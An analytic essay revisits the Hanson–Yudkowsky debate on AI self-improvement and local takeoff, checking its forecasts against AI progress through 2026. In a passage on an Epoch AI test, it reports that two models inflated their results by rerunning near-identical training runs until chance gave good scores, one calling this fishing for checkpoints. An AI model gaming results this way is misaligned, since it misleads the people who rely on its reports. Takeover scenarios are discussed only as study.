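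The most dramatic figures come from OpenAI. Pachocki published a measure of how well 13 of the company's models predict text before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, or seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the measure does not depend on reasoning training, which comes later. Reasoning training therefore can't directly account for the acceleration.

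But the steep part covers less than a year and has a fairly ordinary explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and unused computing power at once. In 2008, Yudkowsky called this a resource overhang, a store of resources behind a locked door, and listed it separately from recursion because it can produce a sudden jump without a feedback loop. An overhang seems the better default explanation until somebody shows that AI did much of the work.

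OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help, in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

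The unevenness matters because the tasks agents can't finish limit how much they can speed up research. Suppose research consisted entirely of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and the ones agents finished took no human time. People would still have to do 54% of the work, so research could go at most 1.85 times as fast. In March the limit would have been 1.3. It would be 10 at a success rate of 90% and 100 at 99%. Steady gains in what agents can do would therefore bring modest speedups for a long time and very large ones near the end. Agents also save people time on tasks they can't finish alone, so the real speedup could be higher than this limit.

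Inventing a new idea and making it work may be among the last tasks to be automated. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen the published method, and each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from rerunning experiments. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

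Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". This clearly resembles Eurisko's self-crediting rule. If people have to check every result, the speed of their checking limits how fast the loop can run.

Two newer models, whose training data probably included the published method, did better but still did not match it, so carrying out an idea was difficult too. The test used only one invention, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement because the models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. Still, the test is the most direct evidence for 2026 on the ability that Yudkowsky thought would matter most, and the models mostly lacked it.

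### The paths Yudkowsky allowed and excluded

On 3 December 2008, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky listed some paths that AI might take if his analysis was right. In the one he most feared, programmers with only partial understanding build a mind that is less capable than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence, and then undergoes an intelligence explosion. In another, the AI can't handle improving itself, so researchers push it along fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. He thought this path less likely and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened.

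AI's progress up to 2026 looks much more like the second path, since the models' own contribution became important only late in the process.

Yudkowsky also named two outcomes that should not happen if his theory was right: an AI improving itself from a low level to that of a very smart human and then stopping, and an AI pushed along by its programmers rising smoothly past the smartest humans and continuing without ever exploding. The second would be fairly clear evidence against his theory. If AIs come to do nearly all AI research better than people can, and progress still rises at a pace people can follow, then the range of conditions that allow gradual progress is much wider than he thought.

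## Engelbart's laboratory and whether one AI project could outrun the rest

A feedback loop could speed up the whole AI industry, or it could run mostly inside one project and put that project far ahead of the others. Hanson thought the second outcome very unlikely. His main counterexample was Douglas Engelbart's computer laboratory of the 1960s, whose members set out to build tools that would help them build better tools.

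### UberTool and the mouse

In "Fund UberTool?", the post that opened the November series, Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists. Companies that make tools also use tools, so tools can improve one another in a circle. Tool A helps make a better B, B helps make a better C, and C helps make a better A. Sometimes a set of tools improves especially quickly this way, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. These storms usually end soon, and he thought no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

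Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that believes it has found a set of tools that can rapidly improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky commented that he would be suspicious of an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan would not act that way.

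The next day Hanson offered a real candidate, Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart had proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. In 1968 he demonstrated his team's system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The 90-minute session included the first public showing of a computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, Irby recalls arriving with no idea what to expect and being "completely blown away".

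Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone else he knew of to carrying out UberTool's plan. Engelbart had understood before almost anyone that computer tools could improve one another, foreseen in detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the team displaced nobody, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Its tools had apparently not made it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

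Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed a few key ideas, and he doubted that traveling through time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, and that these usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Hanson then asked why anyone should find Engelbart's plan more reasonable for a small team of AIs, or for a single AI.

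Hanson chose the strongest example he knew, so the failure of Engelbart's laboratory is more informative than that of a typical one. But Engelbart's team ran out of money, and it showed its inventions publicly, whereas UberTool would have hidden them. Nobody knows how far the team would have got if it had had secure funding and kept its inventions secret.

### What lets a winner pull ahead

Hanson generalized from such cases in "Friendliness Factors". He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and listed 15 factors that affect how far the best firm ends up ahead of the others. The factors below matter most for AI.

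| Factor | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|
| Earlier wins help a competitor win again | Larger |
| A valuable resource is cheap to seize and defend | Larger |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices, not many small ones | Larger |
| Competitors need supplies from one another | Smaller |
| Competitors can learn what the others are doing | Smaller |
| Competitors use the same standards, so they can use what they learn | Smaller |

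Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and suggested more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thought this, together with the advantage from earlier wins, explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Hanson expected emulations to follow the same pattern as computers. In "Emulations Go Foom", he wrote that unequal gains from computers had less to do with who understood the key ideas than with cultures, competing standards, marketing and regulation. He expected some emulation teams to get ahead, but thought enough information would leak to limit their lead.

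Carl Shulman objected that copying would change this. The first firm to emulate brains could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies, all starting with the same aims. Such a workforce could be more cohesive than any cartel in history and have little reason to leak. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that a firm seeking profit would choose people to scan for their skills, not their loyalty. Shulman's point also applies to ordinary AI, since a company can run many copies of one model.

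### Why Engelbart's tools did not compound

Yudkowsky's first reaction to Hanson's example was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He found the idea more plausible after reading part of the 1962 paper, and replied on 26 November in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that the laboratory had not come close to taking over anything but drew different lessons from it.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had underestimated how much of their own thinking people don't notice. A word processor saves a writer the trouble of using a typewriter, but it doesn't help the brain come up with good sentences. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of a writer's work went into handling the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. Engelbart had also imagined users as clever as himself, and his tools couldn't make them so. As an example of more typical software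 development, Yudkowsky cited the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, which took 43 people more than a year and was still unimpressive.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive. Yudkowsky answered that even a 50% gain would not matter much unless it led to further gains. If a first improvement of 50% brings another of 10% and then one of 1%, the team ends up about 1.67 times as productive as before, which is not enough to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

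A private improvement also speeds up only the work that a project does itself. In Yudkowsky's example, a project that produces 1% of the progress it depends on and becomes 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%, the product of the two. The rest of Engelbart's progress came from chip makers, other programmers and the electric company. Yudkowsky wrote that to pull far ahead, a project would have to bring in-house as much as possible of whatever drives its progress. An AI might do this because it could take over the thinking.

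This explains Engelbart's failure well, and it weakens Hanson's example as an argument against a project whose product is a researcher. It also gives a useful standard for judging AI companies. By 2026 they were using their own models for a growing part of their research, so *s* was rising in software. They still depended on outside suppliers for chips and power, as Engelbart had.

### Content and architecture

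By early December the two men had traced much of their disagreement to whether AI improves mostly by gaining content or through better architecture. Hanson defined a system's "content" as its small modular features and its "architecture" as its most important and least modular ones. In a library, the books would be content and the cataloguing system closer to architecture. Many projects can contribute and trade if content matters more, but if architecture does, one project might find the right design and get far ahead of the others.

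Hanson's favorite example of the first approach was Cyc, the project Douglas Lenat turned to after Eurisko. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so his team was typing everyday knowledge into the system by hand so that it would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. He argued that since Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the best self-improving program yet built, he should take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

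Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed testing a program by replacing all its English words with random strings and seeing what it could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would lose nearly everything, because its "knowledge" of Paris was only a label attached to other labels. Hanson replied that the test was unfair, since replacing every word a person spoke or heard would also leave that person unable to converse.

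Yudkowsky argued in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" that even genuine knowledge would be hard for AIs to trade. If two AIs each see an apple and form their own concept of it, what they later learn about apples is in effect written in two different languages. This would be a problem even if they ran the same source code, and a much bigger one if they had different designs. Programmers in 2008 could get ready-made data for a new AI, but they almost never bought knowledge that another AI had learned.

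He thought the same barriers applied to improved algorithms. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI built on different code. An AI able to understand and install another AI's improvements would already be able to do AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then. So each AI's improvements would mostly benefit only that AI.

Hanson answered in "Shared AI Wins" that nearly every new technology begins in a confusing variety of forms and later settles on one. He gave steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail as examples of early forms. He said academic visionaries liked to start from scratch, while commercial developers worked harder to follow standards and share code. He also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

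Yudkowsky asked whether that wasn't roughly what happens with a human baby. Hanson said that a baby inherits a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents then direct its attention and tell it things. By "content" he meant anything that helps a mind focus well, not only facts like the capital of France. He thought any successful AI would need some way to inherit large parts of what humanity already knew. This is a much better position than his defense of Cyc, and it doesn't require anyone to type the knowledge in.

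### Twenty insights

In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, Hanson put numbers on the architectural scenario. Suppose a project finds twenty deep insights in a row, each of which doubles its effectiveness and makes it just capable enough to find the next. The total gain is

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

or about a million. He said this would still be "nowhere near enough", so anyone who feared a local takeoff had to imagine many more insights or much more powerful ones.

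Hanson didn't explain why a millionfold gain was too little. A project that started with the output of a hundred people would need about 26 doublings to match the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008. Twenty doublings, which give the millionfold gain, would leave it about 64 times too small, but only six more insights would close that gap if each doubled its output.

The project's lead over its rivals depends on how quickly they copy each insight. Suppose copying takes four months and each insight is twice as hard to find as the last. The project's growing ability then only just keeps up with the difficulty, and insights might arrive once a year. The rivals are never more than one insight behind, so the leader is never more than twice as effective as they are, even as everyone becomes a million times as effective.

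If all twenty insights are instead equally hard and the first takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and all twenty arrive within two years. Rivals still need four months to copy each one, so when the leader finds the last, they have copied only the first two and the leader is about 260,000 times as effective as they are. Hanson's description, in which each insight gives "just enough extra oomph" to find the next, is closer to the first case, and Yudkowsky's picture of a takeoff is closer to the second.

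Hanson asked what evidence there was for a dense series of powerful insights. In his own experience of AI research, he had seen endless variations on a few recycled architectural ideas, in systems with too little content. Yudkowsky seems to have taken the question seriously. He wrote the next day that he had exhausted himself on a walk, trying to work out the reasons for his view of how much of the problem depended on large insights.

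### AlphaGo Zero

New evidence seemed to arrive in October 2017, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The first versions of AlphaGo had begun by studying games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and played against itself. After three days it was better than any human player, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo so far. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network where earlier versions had used two. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections.)

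Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program had improved when DeepMind discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go. A single laboratory had pulled ahead of everyone else without buying parts from a broad market of AI suppliers. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far out of human reach, all without any recursive self-improvement.

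Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, and that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI. He admitted that he had not predicted the first AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this to mean that reality was more extreme than his position.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, powerful tools existed. Computers had long been superhuman at sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and expected more. But programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools, and he doubted that a single addition would let one team outdo the rest of the world across all the tasks in an economy. Average progress across those tasks had been slow, and he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

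As Hanson said, one program for one game couldn't settle the matter. A better test, suggested by a reader of the exchange, is whether AI systems keep becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complicated. Later events have mostly favored Yudkowsky on that test. If Pachocki is right that modern AI rests largely on one simple training process, the last several years seem to show how much a simple general tool can do. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks badly wrong.

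But AlphaGo Zero was a poor guide to how that tool would work. Developers trained the general systems that followed on as much human writing as they could get, whereas AlphaGo Zero had discarded human knowledge. DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last long. DeepMind had published its method, and in May 2018 researchers at Facebook released an open-source program based on it that beat professional players.

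### The form AI took

Hanson and Yudkowsky's incidental forecasts are easier to check than their main ones. The table compares the incidental forecasts with AI at the end of 2026.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind of machine intelligence comes first? | Emulations, a little more likely than not | Programs that people design | Programs that learn from data |
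| How does it get its knowledge? | By inheriting human content, perhaps typed in as with Cyc | By learning, within a design its makers understand | By learning from human writing, in ways its makers only partly understand |
| What drives progress? | Content and, by 2011, cheaper hardware | Insight into algorithms | Algorithms, data and enormous computing power |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Yes, as standards emerge | Mostly not | Yes, often within months |

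*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, compares predictions in the debate book with what has happened since. Its author concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, or much better, depending on which topics one considers important. Many readers disagreed in the comments.

Hanson's clearest miss was on brain emulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working copy. Hanson had only leaned toward emulations, so this miss should not count too heavily against him. But it removes the basis for much of what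 he wrote about the transition, including his expectation that the first machine workers would have human personalities and motives.

Hanson was also wrong about Cyc. By 2011 he allowed that it might have too little content or the wrong kind, and no leading AI system since has needed it. Companies now begin training their models by feeding raw data to a mathematical architecture, an idea he had called "pure fantasy." But the data are human writing, so the models inherit human knowledge on a vast scale, as Hanson had said they must. One commenter on the 2023 post gave Hanson this point because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating human experts.

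Yudkowsky's worst mistake was about method. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he ridiculed several plans for building AI without understanding intelligence, including buying a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and running the best available neural networks on it. He thought that copying the brain or simulating evolution would work eventually, but he believed that hopes without insight tend to be unjustified. When someone asked whether he used neural networks, he answered "emphatically not". Hanson commented that some systems may just be a mass of details.

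Developers then did something very close to the plan with the supercomputer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the change to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Its makers ran a fairly old kind of neural network on graphics processors, which let them make it much larger. From then until 2020, the computing power used to train AI doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996. Hanson had written by 2011 that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods "more vigorously".

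Yudkowsky's defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that small language models now run on laptops, and that finding the right program takes far more computing power than running it. New ideas also mattered, above all the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. One commenter thought that people in 2008 would have made more progress with that paper than with a shipment of modern chips. This may be right, but it doesn't vindicate Yudkowsky's forecast that insight would matter much more than computing power. Developers also did not find the understanding he thought they would need. His warning that nobody could predict what such an AI would do is a separate claim, and it has held up better.

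### Two paths that should not have happened, and a third

Yudkowsky's theory ruled out self-improvement that stalls at the level of a very smart human and a smooth rise past that level with no explosion. Neither has happened so far, but reasoning models have progressed in a straight line on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so the smooth rise remains possible.

Yudkowsky also ruled out a third path, which he took to be Hanson's, though he admitted he might be misdescribing it. In it, a large and varied population of AIs each has human-level common sense in its own specialty. No single AI is more competent than a person overall, but they trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy takes off together. Yudkowsky compared an AI that could do only one human job to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He didn't think anyone could build a human-level biology researcher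 without building something that could learn many other jobs too.

He was largely right about specialists. The leading systems of 2026 are general models that can each debug a program, summarize a contract and work on a proof. They are still much better at some tasks than at others, but companies didn't have to build separate experts and combine them to get this range.

Yudkowsky was wrong about trade, at least among AI developers. Hanson had predicted that designs would converge, and most of the field now uses transformers. An improvement to the transformer can help with language, speech and images. Developers take a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to a new task. They can also average the weights of two related networks to get one with some of the abilities of both.

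Several commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed this verdict. Averaging works mainly when the networks started from the same trained model, so it would fail for most pairs of language models built by different companies. Another commenter noted that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and throw the old one away, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Both observations are accurate and show that his apple problem was real.

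Developers got around the problem because their models can all read and write human languages. They can train one model on another's answers without access to its internal concepts, a method called distillation. By 2023, hobbyists were using text from OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve much smaller open models. Yudkowsky had thought it would take immense work to create a language in which different AIs could share what they knew, but English works fairly well.

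### How far apart the developers are

The best current evidence on locality is how long other developers take to match the leader. The lead has changed quickly. By Epoch AI's index, Google took it from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later.

Open-weight models give a stricter test because anyone can download and run them, so an advance that reaches them no longer belongs to one project. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary by date and by skill.

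| Measure | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka's comparison, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, September 2026 | about 7 months |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI's original measurement and *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long ago a proprietary model had first reached the score of the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports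 that the UK AI Security Institute also put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months.

A four-month lag is small by the standards of the debate. METR's recent doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete was also a little over four months, so the best open model would be about one doubling behind. The comparison is rough because the lag and the doubling time come from different tests. The longer lags on cyber skills and spatial reasoning suggest that general indexes may understate how far behind the followers are. All these figures compare released models and leave out any that a company uses only in-house.

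The gap between countries is somewhat wider. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies behind them. This looks more like the industry Hanson pictured than one project leaving the world behind, though only a few firms have ever held the lead.

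These gaps are moderate evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast. He was writing mainly about AIs that improve themselves, and a close race beforehand doesn't rule out one project pulling far ahead later. But his evidence that improvements would stay local was that AI projects in 2008 had incompatible designs and shared almost nothing. He said it was up to others to argue that this would change. It has since changed, so anyone persuaded by his argument in 2008 should now consider a local takeoff less likely.

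The same evidence supports Hanson less than it might seem to. Followers stay close partly by learning from the leader's published methods and its models' answers, and a leader can restrict both. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. In Hanson's terms, the leaks are getting smaller, and advanced chips, a scarce resource, are becoming easier to defend.

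A fixed lag would be worth more if progress sped up, just as a secret is worth more in a fast-growing economy. If automated research ran ten times as fast as today's, four months would amount to about ten doublings instead of one. In a joint statement reproduced by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, senior figures at several AI companies wrote that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research.

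Yudkowsky also made an argument in 2008 that doesn't depend on any gap between projects. He told Hanson it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with one another than that people would keep pace with AIs as a group. Even if AIs traded every improvement, biological brains could not install any of them, and humanity would be like a country that couldn't adopt new technology. The AIs might then find it easy to agree to cut people out. Hanson disagreed because he expected AIs to rely on laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and thought they could not easily get rid of humans without endangering those institutions.

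## The dispute over which comparisons are legitimate

Three years before the main debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about which past events can support a forecast about AI. In October 2005, Hanson asked the Extropy mailing list whether people overestimate technical change because they take an inside view of it. Yudkowsky's answer started a disagreement about method that continued through the debate and into his 2013 report.

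### The 2005 exchange

Yudkowsky answered that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to allow an outside view of its timing, and that anyone who tried to put a date on it was "just... plain... screwed". He thought an outside view needed nearly "independent and identically distributed" data, meaning cases that come from the same source and don't influence one another, like repeated rolls of a die. He argued that analogies to past events didn't meet this standard, and that people tended to choose them after deciding what the answer ought to be.

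Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had not required anything so strict. He proposed a reference class for this situation, consisting of all the cases in which someone had predicted an event and said nothing else was like it. A researcher could collect these predictions and find how often the events happened and how long they took.

Yudkowsky thought this was a good example of what goes wrong. Hanson had chosen the class with a fair idea of what it would contain, and could just as well have chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Since nobody kept a list of such predictions, the researcher would also have to decide which ones counted. Suppose a search turns up 100 predictions, of which five came true. If a colleague decides that 60 of the failures never claimed to be unique, the success rate rises from 5% to 12.5%, or five in 40. Kahneman's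 curriculum team had no such choices, because its expert could report what had happened to other teams. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term "outside view" for cases like that one.

Hanson answered the same day that people can do statistics on any set of data, and that Yudkowsky was rejecting a useful method because it was imperfect. He argued that inside views were so often bad that even a crude outside view was usually a big improvement. As evidence he cited simple linear models, which add up a few weighted facts and often beat expert judgment.

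Most of the research on linear models dealt with repeated judgments, such as predicting students' grades, for which investigators had many earlier outcomes, so it gives little support to a forecast based on three or four growth jumps. But Yudkowsky's condition was stricter than necessary. In 2008, a reader of his blog posts suggested that an outside view needs only exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if a forecaster who hasn't seen the results has no reason to bet differently on one than on another. Thesis students are roughly exchangeable even though no two theses are alike. Hanson's growth forecast treated the next jump as exchangeable with the earlier ones, an assumption Yudkowsky would not accept.

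Yudkowsky's own precedents, the first replicator and the rise of humans, also fail his 2005 test. They are very different events billions of years apart, and no domain expert would regard them as the last two times somebody tried much the same thing. He was at least consistent in not taking a date or a growth rate from them.

### Plato and the candle

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in June 2008 with the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, which appeared directly after Hanson's post on the outside view. It starts from an argument in Plato's *Phaedo*. Sleeping and waking are opposites, and each comes from the other. Life and death are also opposites, and death comes from life, so life must come from death. The souls of the dead must therefore exist in the house of Hades. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato knows modern psychology and has an opponent called Phaecrinon.

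Phaecrinon objects that dying and falling asleep are different, and Plato replies that software project managers always say their project is different too. When Phaecrinon points out that Kahneman compared things that were nearly alike, such as one textbook and another, Plato dismisses this as one more plea for a special exception. Using the outside view this way makes its comparisons impossible to challenge, because any objection to a comparison has to mention a difference.

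Phaecrinon then asks how engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon when nobody had done it before. Plato says that engineers have a record of successful calculations, so the outside view itself recommends trusting them. Phaecrinon takes this as an admission that the rule has limits, and suggests comparing life to a candle, which burns out and does not light again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes. He says a man is weak at birth, strong in his prime and weak again in old age, like the sun over a day.

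Comparing death to a candle leads to the opposite conclusion from comparing it to sleep, though the method is the same. Two people who prefer different comparisons have nothing to test, because neither has said anything about how death works. Phaecrinon recommends that people who know anything about the process itself try to imagine it, because if they disagree about the mechanism, they can at least look for evidence of it. He admits that this is difficult and that even a tentative conclusion requires extremely lopsided support.

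Yudkowsky ended with a good objection from Plato. Two people may find it easier to argue about mechanisms but still agree on something foolish, when one of two conflicting outside views would have been closer to the truth.

In the comments, Peter de Blanc restated the problem in terms of probability. A forecaster wants to know

$$P(H \mid D, I)$$

which is the probability of *H* given both the particular data *D* and the background information *I*. An outside view leaves out *D* and uses *P*(*H* | *I*) instead. But the same facts can go into either *D* or *I*, and the answer depends on where the forecaster puts them. For example, a 90-year-old who still runs marathons belongs to the class of 90-year-olds and also to the class of marathon runners, and the two classes have very different chances of living another ten years.

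Hanson was annoyed, and asked whether any social scientists were left on the blog to respond to the suggestion that studies of social transitions were no better than Plato's analogy. Yudkowsky said he was not dismissing economics. He thought Hanson's principles were deep for human economies, but "a deep principle times a surface analogy equals a surface analogy". He was alluding to the rule that the probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability of the less likely one. Someone who is 95% sure of a principle but only 30% sure it carries over to machine minds should be at most 30% sure of both.

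### Uncertainty weakens inside views too

Hanson gave a fuller answer in *Parsing The Parable* (2008), where he first complained that Yudkowsky had offered "a long Jesus-like parable" instead of speaking plainly. He said he had never claimed that his outside view was the only one, or the best, or that it overruled every inside view. He thought inside and outside views were typically about equally valuable. This is milder than his original post, where he predicted that people would continue "excess inside viewing" even after hearing that outside viewing works better. Yudkowsky's Plato was a caricature, but it exaggerated a preference for outside views that Hanson had expressed in that post.

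Hanson's main point was that greater uncertainty does not necessarily make inside views more valuable relative to outside views. Anyone taking an outside view has to choose which cases to include, how to describe them and what kind of statistical model to fit. When people know little about the subject, they disagree more about these choices, and the outside view becomes less useful. But anyone taking an inside view also has to choose a few factors to study and guess what values they might have.

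Yudkowsky's own equation for self-improvement supports Hanson here, because growth explodes only if the exponent is above 1, and nobody had measured it. Whether the value is 0.9 or 1.1 can be as hard to settle as whether life resembles a candle, though researchers can at least try to measure the exponent.

Hanson ended by asking for "clear reviewable results" from an inside analysis, especially on how unequally people would share the gains from the next transition. So far he had only seen people point out that nobody could rule out huge inequality, which he considered a weak argument.

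### Asking how things work inside

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, posted on 22 June 2008, Yudkowsky traced his distrust of analogies to a principle he had held at 15, "simulation over similarity". A computer chip can add because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. The chip would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus.

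Hanson commented that someone who understood the relevant abstractions might see causal similarities where Yudkowsky saw superficial ones. This was a fair reply, because Hanson's June post had offered three causes for the shrinking gains of early adopters rather than just extending a trend.

Yudkowsky's main example of a bad analogy was the neural network. He wrote that building one and expecting it to think made no more sense than building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk. He added that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without mentioning brains, how the program would produce intelligence. As a later commenter remarked, this has aged poorly. Developers built highly capable neural networks without being able to give such an explanation.

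Yudkowsky was right that a resemblance to the brain guaranteed nothing, and the small networks of the 1980s were not very capable. But he was wrong to give the resemblance no weight. Brains were the only known example of general intelligence, so even a loose resemblance was some reason to give neural networks better odds than most designs.

### The weak inside view

By November, Yudkowsky had turned his objections into a scheme with three kinds of problem, which he set out in "The Weak Inside View".

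| Kind of problem | Example | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|
| People can predict precisely how each part will behave | The path of the first Moon rocket | Strong inside view: calculate the result |
| Many past cases had similar causes, and planners tend to be too optimistic | Finishing a textbook | Outside view: use the past results |
| The underlying causes have changed | Self-improving AI | Weak inside view: draw rough conclusions where the support is lopsided |

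A weak inside view might justify saying that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not exactly chosen to avoid numbers. He was surprised when Hanson suggested at a conference in Oxford that they check Yudkowsky's theory against historical growth rates, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers.

Yudkowsky was suspicious of comparisons that extended a trend past a change in whatever had produced it, and his main example was Moore's law. In 2008 he would not have bet against extending the trend to 2015, since much the same kind of engineers would still be designing the chips. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended it well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. If superintelligent machines were designing the chips by then, Yudkowsky saw no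 reason for the old trend to hold. Trends can also break without any such change. House prices had fallen after a long rise, though real estate itself had not changed very much.

The scheme doesn't specify who decides which row a problem belongs in. To put AI in the last row, one must already believe that its causes differ greatly from those of past growth, which Hanson disputed. The scheme also has no measure of "lopsided", so a person who finds an argument overwhelming will tend to judge it lopsided enough. Yudkowsky wondered how well weak inside views had fared when they conflicted with a trend, but he could not think of a case to check.

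The method allows rough predictions, such as that progress will speed up once AI joins in the research. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 may be an example, though AI may not have been the main cause.

Yudkowsky did not always follow his own warning. He inferred from the evolution of the human brain that improving minds need not get much harder, and used this as a reason to expect rapid self-improvement in AI. But the brain evolved by natural selection, which is very different from an AI redesigning itself. In "Hard Takeoff" he considered the possibility that deliberate design would find the easy improvements first and then slow down, and treated it as a "fairy tale" that somebody might make up to get a gentle takeoff. Yet a better search might well use up the easy improvements sooner, and by his own rule he could not use the evolutionary record to rule this out.

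### The hammer

Hanson disliked the contrast between "surface analogies" and inside views, and on 19 November his "Abstraction, Not Analogy" offered a different way to frame the choice. An abstraction keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest. For example, to work out how hard a hammer hits, one needs its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. To see why nobody should hold it up in a lightning storm, one needs to know only that it is long and conducts electricity. Its texture and color matter only for displaying it on a wall.

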